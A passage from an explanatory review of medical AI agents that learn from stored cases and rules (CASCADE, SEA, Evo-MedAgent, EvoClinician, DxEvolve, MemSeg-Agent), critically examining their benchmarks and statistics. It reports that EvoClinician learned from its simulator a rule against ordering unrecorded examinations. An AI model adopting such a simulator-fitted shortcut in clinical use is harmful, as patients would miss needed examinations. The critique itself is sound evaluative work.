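A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a different program from the one the researchers tested. The square-root rate requires the reranker's network to be at least T⁷ units wide, which is about 3 × 10²⁴ units for the 3,136 cases in the diagnosis test. The tested reranker is an ordinary pretrained language network with updates that take less computation and happen less often. The bound on retrieval regret also covers only the choice among the 32 candidates, so it doesn't account for useful records that the fixed embedding model left out. The theorem reasonably explains why the method might work,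 but it doesn't guarantee that the method is safe for a hospital to use.

### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested CASCADE on 16 tasks, mostly with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. On the 12 tasks that the model answered in a single turn, the frozen model alone averaged 48.33%. Adding a case memory with a fixed reranker (plain case reuse) raised the average to 63.76%, and training the reranker raised it to 66.68%. About 84% of the total improvement therefore came from adding the memory, and the rest came from training the reranker.

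*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* also found that simply accumulating successes raised an agent's success rate from 73% to 89% on a set of simulated household tasks.

The researchers compared CASCADE with REINFORCE+LoRA, which changes weights during use by training a small adapter to make rewarded answers more likely. CASCADE did better on 9 of the 12 tasks and averaged 7.75 points higher. The table shows results for the medical and health-record tasks separately.

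| Task | Frozen model | Plain case reuse | CASCADE | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 49 options | 63.8% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 76.9% |
| Medication recommendation | 12.8% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 13.9% |
| Specialty referral, 19 options | 51.4% | 56.3% | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| Triage level | 48.6% | 51.8% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Database questions about patients | 20.8% | 44.0% | 55.8% | not tested |

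The diagnosis result looks impressive, but the patients in that dataset are synthetic. Referral and triage used real emergency patients, and there the memory added only 3 to 5 points and the trained reranker about half a point. Weight updates did slightly better on both, although CASCADE overtook them when it showed the model four past cases instead of one. (Another table in the paper has the referral and triage figures the other way round, so one of the two must have the labels swapped.)

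The medication task has a lenient definition of success. An answer counts as right if the drugs shared by the recommendation and the real prescription make up more than 20% of all the different drugs in the two lists. If a patient received ten drugs and the model recommended ten, four matches would be enough (4/16 = 25%), even though six of the recommended drugs were not in the prescription. This task accounts for more than half of CASCADE's average lead over weight updates. Without it, the lead falls from 7.75 points to 3.9.

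Of the five tasks in the table, the database questions benefit most from training the reranker, gaining nearly 12 points. These questions test whether the agent can write working code, for example to count how often a patient had a certain laboratory test, rather than clinical judgement.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 20.9% across all 16 tasks, which must mean percentage points, although the abstract doesn't make this clear. On the 12 single-turn tasks alone, the gain was 18.35 points, or 38% in relative terms. Even if the other four tasks had started at 100% and stayed there, the relative gain in the overall average would have been 22%, which is already more than 20.9%.

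According to Guo and colleagues, CASCADE needs less than 4 GB of graphics memory, which an ordinary consumer card has. This figure must leave out the language model, because 32 billion weights at two bytes each take up 64 GB. A hospital that runs its own model would need hardware for both, but one that uses a vendor's model would need only enough for CASCADE. The method also worked with gemini-2.0-flash, a Google model the researchers accessed online, raising diagnosis accuracy from 69.7% to 90.3%.

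Smaller models benefit as well. With CASCADE, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 got 70.0% of diagnoses right, more than the 32-billion version without it. But on medication recommendation, the 4-billion version scored close to zero with every method because it had almost no successes to store. The 8-billion version was right only 5.9% of the time without CASCADE, but that gave it enough successes to reach 54.9% with CASCADE.

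Corrections should solve this problem, since every case can then enter the memory with the right answer. When the researchers simulated this, storing every case improved most tasks compared with storing a selection, but four got worse, including medication recommendation and referral. They suggest the reranker could not learn to handle so many varied records in the time available.

### When the right answer changes

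The theorem assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover changes in the mix of patients. When a new kind of patient appears, old records stay correct, but few or none describe similar patients. The coverage gap therefore widens until the agent has some successes to store. CASCADE seems to handle such changes. When the researchers added 134 unfamiliar household tasks to the end of a stream, it succeeded on nearly twice as many of them as the frozen model alone.

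A change in the right answer is more serious, because it breaks the assumptions that similar cases have similar answers and that a record keeps its value. Once the landlord replaces the heaters, every record of carbon monoxide poisoning from that building suggests the wrong diagnosis for new patients. A larger memory makes this worse because it is more likely to contain a close but outdated match.

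The selection rule doesn't detect such a change. The matrix A only grows, so the uncertainty about a familiar kind of case keeps shrinking even if the answer has changed. The software therefore explores least where it has the most outdated experience.

The estimated value becomes accurate again sooner when it is based on less history. Suppose a record led to the right answer in 90 of its first 100 uses and then always fails. If the software averages over all uses, the estimate falls to 50% after 80 failures. If it averages over only the last 20, the estimate falls that far after about nine. Nine failures would still take more than four months for a condition that a clinic sees twice a month. An estimate from 20 uses is also less precise than one from a longer history.

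The theoretical version of CASCADE learns from the whole history. The practical version trains on recent cases, which should help it adapt faster, but it never deletes a record. Guo and colleagues leave forgetting to future work.

The CASCADE experiments provide little evidence about how well any of this works under drift, because the cases in every medical task were shuffled. Shuffling spread any change over the years in the hospital's patients or practice evenly through the stream. Only one of the 12 single-turn tasks, diagnosing faults from computer logs, kept its original order. CASCADE's gain on that task was the smallest of all, 2.1 points, although the frozen model was already right 84% of the time.

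### Memory or new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a general-purpose study, compared how eight methods handle changes in knowledge. The methods rewrite prompts, change weights or compress earlier material. No method was best for every kind of change. Online reinforcement learning, which changes weights in response to rewards, adapted best to updated facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards. None of the eight retrieves past cases, so the results apply to CASCADE only indirectly.

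arxiviq's summary, which has the same title, gives figures for these results, all from one model with 8 billion weights. On updated facts, a reinforcement-learning method gained 6.2 points without getting worse on facts that had stayed the same. Two methods designed to keep a model close to its earlier version did badly, and their scores on unchanged facts fell by half. On a task with noisy rewards, judging the sentiment of company reports over several years, the reinforcement-learning method collapsed and one of the cautious methods did well. Clinical outcomes are often noisy too. A hospital that trained on whether patients came back would probably be in the second situation.

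The summary also describes a method that forgot even though its weights never changed. The method keeps rewriting a prompt, and it lost nearly 40% of its performance on financial questions when it moved on to biology. New lessons can overwrite old ones in such a prompt, which a case memory avoids by keeping each record separate.

Adding a single new fact to a model's weights is difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. Varied training examples helped the models use a new fact in unseen questions more than repeating one example did. A corrected patient record provides only one example, so a hospital would have to write variations of it before training, whereas a memory can use the record as it is.

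Plain retrieval also has problems when facts change. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) built a benchmark from dated evidence about real events. Plain retrieval and several methods that change weights all struggled on it, with failures that included forgetting and answers that mixed up different points in time. The researchers propose arranging the retrieved evidence into a graph of how each event developed, which requires no training. A hospital could do the equivalent by dating every record and linking it to later changes, so that the model receives the record of the man's poisoning together with a note that the landlord has since replaced the heaters. Dates alone would not be enough, because an old record may still be correct.

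Some methods fall between the two approaches. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* retrieves past experiences and uses them to adjust the frozen model's output scores instead of adding text to its input. A hospital could use this method only if its vendor gave it access to those scores.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing a released model's weights is losing its certification, because test reports and outside approvals all refer to one exact file. A memory leaves that file unchanged, but new records in the memory can also change the model's answers.

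Memory is the better choice for specific lessons that come from a few patients and that staff may have to withdraw, like the one about the heaters. Weight updates are more promising when the lesson is a general tendency spread over many cases and the verdicts are reliable. Triage may be an example, since weight updates to the 4-billion-weight model scored 44.7% on the task labelled triage, compared with 36.3% for CASCADE with the same model.

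No study has compared the two approaches on patient data in which the correct answers changed over time. Researchers could run both on old records in date order, across a known change such as the 2016 redefinition of sepsis, and count how many patients each got wrong before its accuracy recovered.

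## Diagnostic tests with feedback after every case

CASCADE keeps successful cases as they are and learns which one to show a frozen model. In three other systems, tested on streams of medical cases, a language model decides what to record, including general rules. SEA (Li and colleagues) diagnosed emergency-room patients. *Evo-MedAgent* (Shen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions about chest X-rays, and *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that had to question simulated patients and order tests. All three agents received feedback on each case before the next.

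### SEA's two memories

SEA keeps its case memory in one list and its rule memory in another. The case list holds at most K records. The language model manages both lists through four actions:

- **List** shows the current cases and rules.
- **Append** adds the latest case.
- **Pop** removes chosen cases when the list is nearly full.
- **Consolidate** turns the removed cases into short rules, such as a link between a symptom and a disease.

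Suppose the list holds 50 cases and the emergency department sees 50 patients a day. The record of the man with carbon monoxide poisoning would leave the list within about a day unless the agent kept it. His neighbour came nine days later, and by then the agent might have only a general rule about carbon monoxide. The rule would still help her, but it would probably not mention the block of flats.

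### Training before the test

Before freezing SEA's weights for the emergency-room test, Li and colleagues trained the model to manage these lists. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights and the training cases of MedCaseReasoning, a dataset of difficult published cases. The method was reinforcement learning. The model attempts each case several times, here eight, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. If the two parts of the score have the same maximum weight, an attempt scores

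w × (5 if right, −5 if wrong) − (1 − w) × 3 × (stored cases / K)

where w rises from 0 to 1 over the training stream. Halfway through, with the case list half full, a right answer scores 1.75 and a wrong one −3.25.

At the start, only the second part counts. Li and colleagues intend this part to make the agent build up its memory early, but the formula only penalises a long case list, so an agent that stored nothing would get the best early score. The attempt in which the model writes a rule also scores no higher if that rule helps a patient ten cases later. Training may therefore have taught the model mainly to keep its case list short and to use what is in memory.

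SEA's results in the emergency-room test come from a model that its developers had trained to use a memory. A hospital that accesses its model through a vendor couldn't repeat that training, but it could still add the memory to a model without it, a setup Li and colleagues also tested.

### Choosing from 200 diagnoses

On MedCaseReasoning's test cases, each solved separately, the larger SEA model chose the right diagnosis from 200 candidates 92.46% of the time. The same Qwen model scored 45.11% untrained. It scored 77.32% when Li and colleagues gave it no memory and rewarded only right answers. (The paper's abstract gives SEA's lead as 19.6%, which is a relative figure. The difference is 15 points.)

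The candidate lists may have made the task easier. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, search a pool of about 800 disease names for those most closely related to the right answer, then drew the 199 wrong options from the results. This stops a model from succeeding just by picking the only lung disease on the list. But it also means that the list can reveal what kind of disease the patient has. The list for a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning would include most of the other poisonings in the pool, so a model could suspect poisoning even if the triage note gave no sign of it. A model trained on such lists could learn to use these clues.

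Li and colleagues also trained versions of the model that lacked parts of the design:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 77.32% |
| Case memory only, no penalty for stored cases | 82.25% |
| Rule memory only, no penalty | 72.44% |
| Both memories, no penalty | 47.41% |
| Full SEA | 92.46% |

Removing the penalty from the full design halved its accuracy, to 47.41%. Li and colleagues describe this as below the untrained model, but it is slightly above that model's 45.11%. They attribute the drop to noise and conflicting signals from an unregulated memory, but the version with only a case memory also had no penalty and did well. Such a large drop could also mean that one training run went wrong, which repeating the run would show. It is unclear what the memories contained in this test, because the agent was supposed to solve each case without experience from the others.

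### The emergency-room stream

For the stream test, Li and colleagues used ER-Reason, a dataset of real emergency-room records from the University of California, San Francisco. It covers 3,984 visits by 3,437 adults between March 2022 and March 2024 (Molina, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026, *ER-REASON*). The agent saw each case once, chose a diagnosis from 200 candidates and was then given the right answer. The last column of the table shows how much higher each system's accuracy was over the first 100 cases than over the first 10.

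| System | Accuracy over the whole stream | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion weights, untrained | 44.61% | 6 points |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 56.82% | 1 point |
| Same model, fine-tuned, with memory | 54.21% | 21 points |
| Same model, rewarded only for right answers | 59.06% | 3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.16% | 13 points |
| GPT-5.2 with memory | 69.44% | 17 points |
| SEA, 4 billion weights | 68.50% | 32 points |
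| SEA, 8 billion weights | 72.14% | 35 points |

The best evidence for the memory is that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 16.3 points with it, without any training. This compares the same model with and without the memory, so differences between models can't explain the gain. The fine-tuned Qwen model lost 2.6 points with the same memory, so memory doesn't help every model that hasn't learned to use it.

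SEA beat GPT-5.2 with memory by only 2.7 points. Li and colleagues don't state how many cases were in the stream. If there were 100, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 6 points (its standard error). Still, matching GPT-5.2 is impressive for a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

A hospital could not give its model a list of 200 diagnoses that always contains the right one. *ER-REASON* (Mehandru, Zack and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same dataset without such a list, and GPT-5.2 produced exactly the right diagnosis code for 37.73% of visits. On a subset of 194 visits, it chose correctly 61.3% of the time when given five options and all the evidence. That is not far above its 53.16% with 200 options, which suggests that many of the 199 wrong options were easy to rule out.

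ER-Reason treats the diagnosis the emergency doctor entered at the end of the visit as the right answer. If a doctor had sent the man with carbon monoxide poisoning home with a diagnosis of viral illness, the feedback would have marked the agent's wrong diagnosis as correct. A memory can also raise the score by showing which diagnoses the hospital's doctors enter most often and how they word them. This adapts the agent to local practice but doesn't necessarily make its diagnoses more accurate.

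### How much SEA improved

SEA's gain of 35 points is much weaker evidence than its accuracy. Li and colleagues calculated it as

accuracy on cases 1 to 100 − accuracy on cases 1 to 10

and an accuracy based on ten cases has a standard error of about 15 points. With two more right answers among the first ten, SEA's gain would have been 17 points instead of 35.

GPT-5.2 gained 13 points even though it had no memory to carry anything from one case to the next. Both untrained Qwen models gained a little too. The first ten cases were probably harder for these models than the rest, or the models were unlucky on them.

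A bad start also raises the score on this measure. The fine-tuned model gained 21 points with the memory and 1 point without it, but was more accurate without the memory. It probably did much worse on the first few cases with a nearly empty memory than with none. SEA seems to have started badly too. If its accuracy over the first 100 cases was close to its overall 72%, it got about 37% of the first ten right. By the same calculation, the Qwen model rewarded only for right answers got about 56% of them right.

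The reported gains after 50 cases include 15 and 23 points, which can't come from a single run because accuracy over 50 cases minus accuracy over 10 must be a multiple of 2 points. Li and colleagues may have averaged several runs. If every run began with the same ten cases, averaging would not make those cases more typical of the stream.

A better test would run the same model with and without its memory and compare the two on later cases. It should also include a version whose memory always returns nothing. GPT-5.2 with memory seems to have been ahead by about one case over the first ten cases, when it had little stored in memory. This could be chance, but the memory tool also lets the model work through a case in several steps, which might improve its answers even if it stored nothing.

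### Case order and drift

Li and colleagues built SEA partly to cope with drift, but their test doesn't show whether it can. They don't state the order of the cases, and they probably couldn't have used the true chronological order. To protect privacy, the public dataset uses shifted dates and gives only the year of each visit. Molina and colleagues warn that some of these years are placeholders.

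If the order was random, shuffling hid any drift at the hospital, as it did in CASCADE's streams. SEA's model did face one big change, from published case reports to emergency-room notes, but this came before the first case, so the test can't show how quickly a memory adjusts when patients change partway through. Researchers at the hospital presumably have the real dates and could repeat the test in the order patients arrived.

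In 547 of the 3,984 visits, or about one in seven, the patient was already in the dataset. A memory could then contain the same person's previous diagnosis, which would help with a chronic illness but is not evidence of learning about new patients. Such repeat visits would be rare in a random sample of 100, but they could noticeably raise the score in a stream of the full dataset.

### One doctor's view of the rules

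An internal medicine resident rated SEA's reasoning and rules on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.216 for overall trust, 3.946 for the usefulness of the rules, 3.865 for clinical correctness and 2.595 for relevance to the case. All four averages are consistent with 37 ratings (for example, 156/37 = 4.216).

On the correctness scale, a 3 means a noticeable factual problem that could change how someone interprets the case. An average below 4 means that some items scored 3 or lower. A doctor reading one rule might notice such a mistake, but the agent would apply the rule to every patient it seemed to fit.

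Li and colleagues consider the low relevance score natural because rules are supposed to be general. That is reasonable for the rules, but the resident also rated the reasoning about each patient, which should fit that patient. The resident had no doctor-written rules to compare with SEA's. Li and colleagues present the exercise as a qualitative look at the rules, not a definitive assessment.

### Evo-MedAgent's three stores

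Evo-MedAgent stores cases and rules too, and adds a third store for what it learns about its tools:

- **Cases.** Each record holds a short description, the agent's steps, its answer, the right answer, a one-sentence summary and a lesson.
- **Rules.** Each rule has one of three priority levels. The software counts how often the agent used a rule and whether it then answered correctly. It prefers rules with a good record and gives a bonus to rules that the agent has rarely tried.
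- **Tools.** The agent can call other programs, for example to classify an X-ray or outline a structure in it. The software labels each program "trusted", "caution" or "avoid" according to how often it has helped or misled the agent.

In an example from the paper, a 14-year-old had sudden chest pain on the left, fever, and fluid around the left lung. The agent answered "pneumonia", but the fluid was blood, caused by a bony spur on a rib. Afterwards the agent wrote rules not to assume pneumonia when there is no solid-looking lung tissue above the fluid, and to check the ribs when fluid on one side comes with acute chest pain. On a later X-ray of another patient, the agent mistook a shadow for a collapsed lung when it had no memory, but correctly identified a malignant mass when it had its stored rules about fluid.

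Shen and colleagues tested the memory with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, smaller models from OpenAI and Google, on multiple-choice questions with six options. These are the results without outside tools:

| Memory | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 76% |
| Rules only | 71% | 81% |
| Cases only | 78% | 84% |
| Cases and rules | 79% | 87% |

GPT-5.2 improved by a similar amount, from 69% to 81%. The agents used no tools in these runs, so the results don't test the third store, which Shen and colleagues leave for later work. On open-ended questions, the memory raised GPT-5-mini's score from 29% to 40% and Gemini's from 21% to 38%. Even with the memory, both models did far worse on these questions than on multiple-choice ones.

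The 79% for GPT-5-mini is an average over three random orders of the questions, which gave 82%, 76% and 79%. Even in the worst order, the memory added 8 points. But changing the order alone moved the score by up to 6 points, more than half of the average gain. In a hospital, the order in which patients arrive depends on chance, so two hospitals with the same patients could end up with agents of different quality. Adding rules to GPT-5-mini's case memory raised the score by 1 point, which is less than the variation from order, so it isn't evidence that the rules helped.

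### Several questions about one patient

Shen and colleagues took their questions from ChestAgentBench, which *MedRAX* (2025) introduced. The benchmark has 2,500 questions, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 675 patients selected from Eurorad, a database of radiology case reports. That is an average of 3.7 questions per patient. Whatever order the questions are asked in, 1,825 of them (73%) come after another question about the same patient.

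The answer to one question about a patient could therefore help the agent answer another. After each question, the software stores the right answer, and before the next, it retrieves the most similar records, the closest of which will often be from the same patient. Suppose the first question about the 14-year-old asks for the diagnosis, and the software stores "bleeding from a rib spur". If a later question asks what is abnormal near the fluid, the agent no longer has to find the spur on the X-ray. Shen and colleagues do not describe any step that keeps one patient's questions apart.

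This might not account for the whole gain. GPT-5-mini got 32% of questions wrong without a memory. If 73% of those mistakes were on patients it had already seen, mistakes on such patients made up 23% of all questions. Earlier answers about the same patient would have had to correct almost half of these mistakes to produce an 11-point gain. That is a lot, but some effect of this kind seems likely, and it would also explain why stored cases helped much more than rules.

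Researchers could settle this by testing one question per patient. With 675 questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be less than 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a gain of 11. Alternatively, they could block the software from retrieving earlier records of the same patient.

The overlap doesn't matter for a system that learns nothing during the test. *X-Ragent* (2026), for example, describes an X-ray model whose developers kept all of ChestAgentBench out of its training. Testing an agent with a memory also requires separating the test questions from one another.

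### EvoClinician and the cost of tests

SEA and Evo-MedAgent receive the facts of the case at the start, but EvoClinician has to ask for them. He et al. built a benchmark, Med-Inquire, from 915 cases published in ten medical journals. The agent starts with a short description of the problem. At each turn it asks the patient a question, orders a test or submits a diagnosis, and each action has a cost. One language model plays the patient, another returns test results, and a third scores the diagnosis from 0 to 100.

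EvoClinician then goes through a loop:

1. **Diagnose.** The agent questions the patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis.
2. **Grade.** A second model reads the transcript, the score and the costs. It labels each action "high yield", "low yield", "inefficient" or "critical error".
3. **Evolve.** A third model edits a list of rules in the agent's instructions. It also stores the actions with the strongest labels, together with the situation in which the agent took them.

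The agent receives the score but never the right diagnosis, so its feedback is weaker than in the other two tests. Grading each action partly makes up for this. Without these grades, the average score with Google's gemini-3-pro dropped from 59.8 to 54.6, and the cost per case rose by 10%.

He and colleagues compared EvoClinician with the same models working from fixed instructions and no memory:

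| Model | Score, fixed instructions | Score, EvoClinician | Cost, fixed instructions | Cost, EvoClinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro | 48.2 | 59.8 | 1,380 | 1,275 |
| gpt-5.1 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 1,410 | 1,310 |
| MedGemma-27b | 41.0 | 51.1 | 1,425 | 1,328 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 38.9 | 48.0 | 1,440 | 1,345 |

The score is an average across diagnoses, not the percentage that were right. An average of 60 could mean that half the diagnoses scored 95 and half scored 25. Under the benchmark's rubric, a diagnosis that scores between 40 and 69 is only partly correct and would often lead to different tests or treatment.

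The costs are in made-up units. In the paper's sample price list, a blood count costs 15 and a CT scan of the head costs 1,200. With gemini-3-pro, EvoClinician saved 105 units per case, or about one head scan for every eleven patients. The costs don't include delays or the risks of an invasive test.

Learning doesn't always save money. When the agent with gemini-3-pro only kept transcripts of past cases, its score rose by 1.9 points and its cost by 9%. EvoTest, an earlier learning system, scored 57.9 but cost 1,605 per case, so EvoClinician's main advantage over it is a 21% lower cost. When the grader considered only how informative an action was and ignored its price, EvoClinician's score barely changed, at 58.6, but its cost rose to 1,510. A hospital that rewarded an agent only for correct diagnoses could expect it to order more tests.

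Unlike in Evo-MedAgent, rules helped EvoClinician slightly more than stored experience did. It scored 56.7 with only the rules and 55.3 with only the stored actions. This may be because the cases come from journals, which tend to publish unusual ones. The same disease rarely comes up twice, but a habit such as asking about symptoms before ordering a scan is useful for many patients. With so few repeated diseases, Med-Inquire is also a poor test of recurring subtypes.

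### Lessons about the simulator

The model that plays the patient can see the diagnosis. If the agent asks about something the case report doesn't mention, the model makes up an answer that fits the diagnosis. For example, if the agent asked the woman with carbon monoxide poisoning whether her neighbours were ill, and the report didn't mention them, the simulated patient might well answer yes, whereas a real patient might not know. The agent could therefore learn to rely on leading questions, which would work less well in a hospital. He and colleagues acknowledge that the patient model may add plausible but unverified details, and state that the scores do not establish clinical safety.

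Missing test results have the opposite effect. In a published transcript, the agent ordered a neurological examination for a 36-year-old woman with dizziness and blurred vision that had come and gone for 18 years. The case report had no result for it, so the software returned "not available", and the grader labelled the order inefficient. The advice "do not request exam items that are not recorded" was then added to the agent's instructions.

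This rule saves a turn in the simulator but would be harmful in a hospital. A doctor can carry out an examination that nobody has recorded yet, and this patient, who had a tumour at the back of her brain, needed one. A hospital would have to check each rule learned in a simulator for advice like this before using it.

He and colleagues also ran all 915 cases in one fixed order. Case order changed Evo-MedAgent's result by 6 points, so they would need to repeat the test in other orders to see how much of EvoClinician's result depends on the order.

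### Feedback, cases and models

All three agents received feedback on each case before seeing the next, whereas diagnoses in Kopanitsa's organisation took weeks to arrive. A department with 50 patients a day and a two-week delay would see 700 patients before the agent could use its first correction. SEA's improvement was measured over 100 cases, so in that department it would finish all of them before it could start improving. Shen and colleagues note that feedback in real use is often delayed, incomplete or wrong, and none of the three tests deliberately included such feedback.

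The cases were also tidier than a hospital's. ER-Reason includes only visits with a specified diagnosis, an emergency doctor's note and a discharge summary, and the other two benchmarks use published cases with known answers. In a real department, some patients leave without a clear diagnosis, so an agent there would face the problem of selective labels.

None of the papers reports how accuracy changed on a recurring subtype. Shen and colleagues write that stored cases help most with patterns that recur and rules with new combinations, but their results don't separate the two. Researchers could number each appearance of a diagnosis in the stream and calculate

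gain at appearance k = accuracy with memory − accuracy without memory

for all diagnoses at their first, second and third appearance, and so on. If the memory fixes recurring mistakes, the gain should be near zero at the first appearance and grow from there. ER-Reason would suit this better than collections of rare cases, because some of its diagnoses presumably come up many times.

No doctor treated a patient using the agents' answers, so the tests can't show whether patients would do better. An agent that names the right disease more often helps patients only if the doctor would otherwise have missed the disease and knowing it changes the treatment.

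The models are also older than the strongest ones available in October 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a memory to correct. But EvoClinician improved gemini-3-pro by 11.6 points and the weaker gpt-4o-mini by 9.1, so stronger models may make better use of what they store. Neither effect is large enough in these tests to predict what a memory would add to a current model.

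## Tests in a different hospital or patient population

Li and colleagues ran SEA's stream test on patients from a single health system, so the test can't show whether a memory helps when the setting changes. A hospital that adopts such an agent needs to know whether a memory built elsewhere will help its own patients, and whether the agent can build a new one on site.

The carbon monoxide agent's rule about testing for carbon monoxide in the heating season would help in any cold city, but its record of the man in the block of flats would be of little use elsewhere, because another city's faulty heaters are in other buildings. The agent would have to learn about those from local patients.

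### Lessons from Boston, patients in Beijing

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, tested whether a memory carries over to a different hospital or patient population. To diagnose a patient, their agent, DxEvolve, starts with the patient's history, then requests a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans, and sees only the results it requests. It can also search PubMed (a database of medical research), 35 clinical guidelines and its own memory. It must name a diagnosis within 20 steps.

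After each training case, the language model writes a lesson. The lesson describes the kind of patient, so that the software can find the lesson later, and advises on which tests to order and how to interpret the findings. While writing, the model has the correct diagnosis, a list of the tests the patient's doctors ordered and automatic comments on its own choices.

In one case, a woman who had previously had abdominal surgery came in with pain on the right side of her abdomen, vomiting and chills. The agent diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue, but she had cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The resulting lesson was to check the gallbladder by ultrasound first in such patients and not to infer an obstruction too quickly from earlier surgery.

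The lessons came from 2,000 patients with acute abdominal pain at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC records. All had appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. Ren and colleagues tested the agent on 400 other patients from the same dataset, then on 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing, without adding lessons from Beijing. Of the Beijing patients, 243 had a disease that the memory covered. The other 50 had a disease it did not cover, either a liver abscess or a urinary tract infection.

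The table shows gains averaged across four frozen models, apparently in percentage points. The baseline is an earlier agent that also requests tests step by step. The last column compares DxEvolve with and without its memory.

| Patients | Gain over the baseline | Gain from the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Beijing, covered diseases, records translated into English | 10.2 | 5.0 |
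| Beijing, original Chinese records | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Beijing, diseases absent from the memory | 17.1 | 4.5 |

DxEvolve seems to have worked as well in Beijing as in Boston, judging by its gains over the baseline. But the memory's contribution fell by almost half, from 9.1 points to 5. For diseases absent from the memory, about three-quarters of the gain came from other parts of the design, such as how the agent plans its requests.

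The figure of 4.5 points is also very uncertain. It is the average of the gains for two diseases, and only 11 patients had one of them, a urinary tract infection. The whole gain is equivalent to each model correctly diagnosing one more of those 11 patients. The gain of 5 points for the covered diseases is slightly less uncertain. If each disease counts equally in that average too, the gain is equivalent to each model correctly diagnosing four or five more of the 30 patients with appendicitis.

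The memory may help partly by narrowing the possible answers. Every lesson came from a patient with one of four diseases, and the two lessons published in full both name the correct disease. The agent has no list of options, but it could infer from a few searches of its memory that the answer is usually one of these four. This was always true in Boston, and it was true of the covered diseases in Beijing. Ren and colleagues could measure the effect by giving the names of the four diseases to the agent without a memory.

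The clue would have been misleading for patients with a liver abscess or a urinary tract infection, so any gain for them must have come from more general advice. *EMR* (2026) also found that lessons from one set of medical questions remained useful on others. Such questions depend less on how a particular hospital works, so this result is weaker evidence about moving a memory between hospitals.

The Beijing test shows little about whether advice on laboratory tests carries over to a different hospital. Because of how the hospital had stored its records, a request for laboratory tests returned all the results together. An agent with poor advice about which blood test to order would still have received the result it needed.

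### How DxEvolve's memory grew

In Boston, the lessons from the first 1,000 patients raised accuracy by 8.97 points, and those from the next 1,000 raised it by 0.9. Weaker models stopped improving, while stronger ones kept improving slightly.

The early plateau is encouraging for a hospital that wants results soon, but the dataset contains only four diseases, so the first 1,000 patients included an average of 250 with each. If the agent needs that many, a clinic that sees two patients a month with a given condition would take more than ten years to see 250. An emergency department sees hundreds of conditions, so 1,000 patients may not be enough there.

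Lessons from mistakes, which CASCADE would not have stored, seemed especially valuable. Ren and colleagues looked at patients whom the agent diagnosed correctly with its memory but incorrectly without it. For these patients, the agent had retrieved more lessons from earlier misdiagnoses than it did for patients in general.

However, the comparison is flawed because the agent, when it had no memory, misdiagnosed every patient in the first group, and difficult patients tend to resemble earlier difficult patients. The agent would therefore retrieve more lessons from misdiagnoses even if those lessons were no better than others. A fairer test would delete the lessons from misdiagnoses in one run and an equal number of other lessons in a second run, then compare the accuracy.

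Two doctors rated lessons without knowing when the model had written them. Twenty lessons from the last 300 patients averaged 4.47 out of 5, and twenty from the first 300 averaged 4.17. Despite their higher ratings, later lessons made up a smaller share of what the agent retrieved (12.4% to 13.5%, depending on the model) than of the memory (about 15%).

The paper's abstract compares DxEvolve's accuracy of 90.4% with 88.8% for clinicians on a separate set of 80 Boston patients, a difference of about one patient. The clinicians, who took part in an earlier study, had the complete record from the start, while DxEvolve had to request each piece of evidence. But DxEvolve had lessons from the dataset's other 2,320 patients, who all had one of the same four diseases. Ren and colleagues describe the clinicians' score as a point of reference, not a head-to-head comparison.

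### Correcting heart ultrasounds at a new site

DxEvolve never wrote lessons from its patients in Beijing, so we don't know whether local lessons would have helped more. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Adaptation from Weight Space to Memory Space*, tested learning at a new site, but on a different kind of task. Their system, MemSeg-Agent, does segmentation, which means outlining organs in medical images. Doctors use the outlines to measure, for example, how much blood the heart pumps.

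MemSeg-Agent uses SAM 2, a general-purpose model that can take an earlier image and its correct outline as a guide to the next image. The researchers kept SAM 2's weights frozen and trained a small starting memory on heart ultrasounds from a dataset called CAMUS. They then applied the system to ultrasounds from another dataset, CardiacUDA, where it works as follows:

1. The model outlines a heart chamber, guided by the starting memory and the most similar stored corrections.
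2. If the outline is poor, a clinician redraws it.
3. The software compares the corrected image with those in memory. If none has a similarity of at least 0.95, it stores the correction as a new entry.
4. Otherwise, it merges the correction with the closest entry.

Each entry is a set of numbers, and the merging rule is

new entry = old entry + η × (correction − old entry)

where η is between 0 and 1. If η were 0.5, the new entry would lie halfway between the two, and after three merges the original would account for one-eighth of it. Old corrections therefore fade as new ones arrive, which would be useful under drift. But merging also mixes data from different patients, so a hospital couldn't remove one patient's contribution by deleting an entry. Staff can't read the entries either, as they could a written rule.

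Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × area of overlap / (area of the model's outline + area of the correct outline)

If each outline covers 100 pixels and the two share 80, the score is 80%. On the original kind of ultrasound, the system averaged 90.45%. At the new site, it averaged 19.79% with only its starting memory and 77.93% with corrections. The system scored close to zero when its memory was filled with random or unrelated content, so the content of the memory matters.

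A second experiment compared merging with storing every correction separately:

| Chamber | Starting memory only | Corrections stored separately | Corrections merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle | 31.16% | 83.10% (29 entries) | 82.41% (22 entries) |
| Left atrium | 8.42% | 73.38% (114 entries) | 73.45% (40 entries) |
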